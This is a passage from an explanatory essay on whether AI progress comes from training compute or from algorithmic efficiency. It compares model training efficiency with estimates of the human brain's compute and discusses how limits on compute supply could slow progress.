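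These findings conflict less than they seem to. METR ruled out an acceleration in the growth of training compute, but not growth itself. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, scale-dependent improvements can keep producing gains. A 2026 model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP can be small by current standards, but that is still thousands of times the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP that Gundlach and colleagues took as typical for a notable model in 2023, so it can benefit from changes that work best at scale.

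The findings also concern different stages of training. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predict text, while much of the recent improvement came from reinforcement learning and specialized data. According to IT之家, Kaplan found almost no difference among Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet in pre-training loss, which measures text prediction, but their scores on Anthropic's index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

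Companies also use a great deal of compute that isn't counted in a finished model's training total. They run experiments, try training methods that fail, and may train larger models whose outputs they use to teach smaller ones. So a small final training run doesn't show that a company could have developed the model with modest resources. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

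Anthropic could help outsiders settle this by reporting how it divides its compute and how much of its AI research is done by AI, as it proposes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. If experimental compute grew much faster during 2026 than before, that would support Tadepalli's explanation, but if it grew at the old rate, AI labour would look more important.

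Kaplan also says that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Studies that rely on such estimates may therefore have mismeasured the rate of algorithmic progress. For example, if the estimates were accurate for old models but three times too high for new ones, the studies would have missed a threefold gain in efficiency. Estimates that were too high by the same factor every year would not change the trend.

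### How far efficiency could still rise

The usual comparison is with the human brain. At Cotra's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second, a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first 32 years. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP uses a hundred times as much, so matching the brain's efficiency would require a further 100-fold gain. If efficiency tripled every year, that would take about four years.

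The answer depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. If the brain does the equivalent of only 10^13 FLOP per second, models must still become 10,000 times more efficient to match it, whereas at 10^17 today's models are already as efficient as the brain by this measure. Even on the central estimate, GPT-3 took less compute to train than a brain uses in 32 years, yet it couldn't do what a 32-year-old can.

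The comparison also leaves out how much more a model has to learn than one person does, and the head start that evolution gives people. If that head start explains much of why people learn efficiently, a model trained from random parameters might never learn as efficiently as a person does in a lifetime.

The gap in data looks much larger. Llama 3.1's training text was about 110,000 times as long as everything a child hears by age 12. If developers could close that gap without using more compute per token, training would take 1/110,000 as much compute. But so far, methods such as ensembles have reduced the data needed by using extra compute, so needing far less data may reduce total compute only slightly, or not at all.

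Byrnes guesses that the brain's learning algorithm needs about a thousandth of the compute of 2022 language models, which implies a gap of similar size. If those models took around 10^24 FLOP, the brain's algorithm would need about 10^21, or 100,000 times less than 10^26. This assumes that the algorithm is simple enough for people to find and that it runs well on ordinary chips, and nobody has shown either.

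None of these comparisons shows the maximum possible efficiency. If a brain can learn something with 10^24 FLOP, that much efficiency is physically possible, but a machine might do better. Evolution had to build brains from slow cells that together use about 20 watts, and each person has to learn almost everything from the beginning, whereas engineers can copy a trained network exactly.

Cotra instead capped the total savings after 2020 at one to five orders of magnitude. If efficiency has improved threefold a year since then, it has already risen about 700-fold, or nearly three orders of magnitude. At that rate, a cap of three orders of magnitude would mean that progress is almost over. Recent evidence suggests otherwise, so a cap that low now looks unlikely, at least for programming and mathematics.

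METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, compute or data would stop progress within the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times as new information came in, and said it wasn't confident in the conclusion.

The supply of compute may constrain progress before algorithms reach any limit of their own. Anthropic and OpenAI have increased their compute faster than the world total has grown, partly by taking a larger share of that total. Epoch AI expects that they could hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their compute could grow only about as fast as total production. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so faster growth in production would require dramatic economic changes. Slower growth in compute would mean fewer additional experiments and smaller gains from improvements that depend on scale.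 Whether AI researchers could make up for this depends largely on whether they can learn enough from small experiments.
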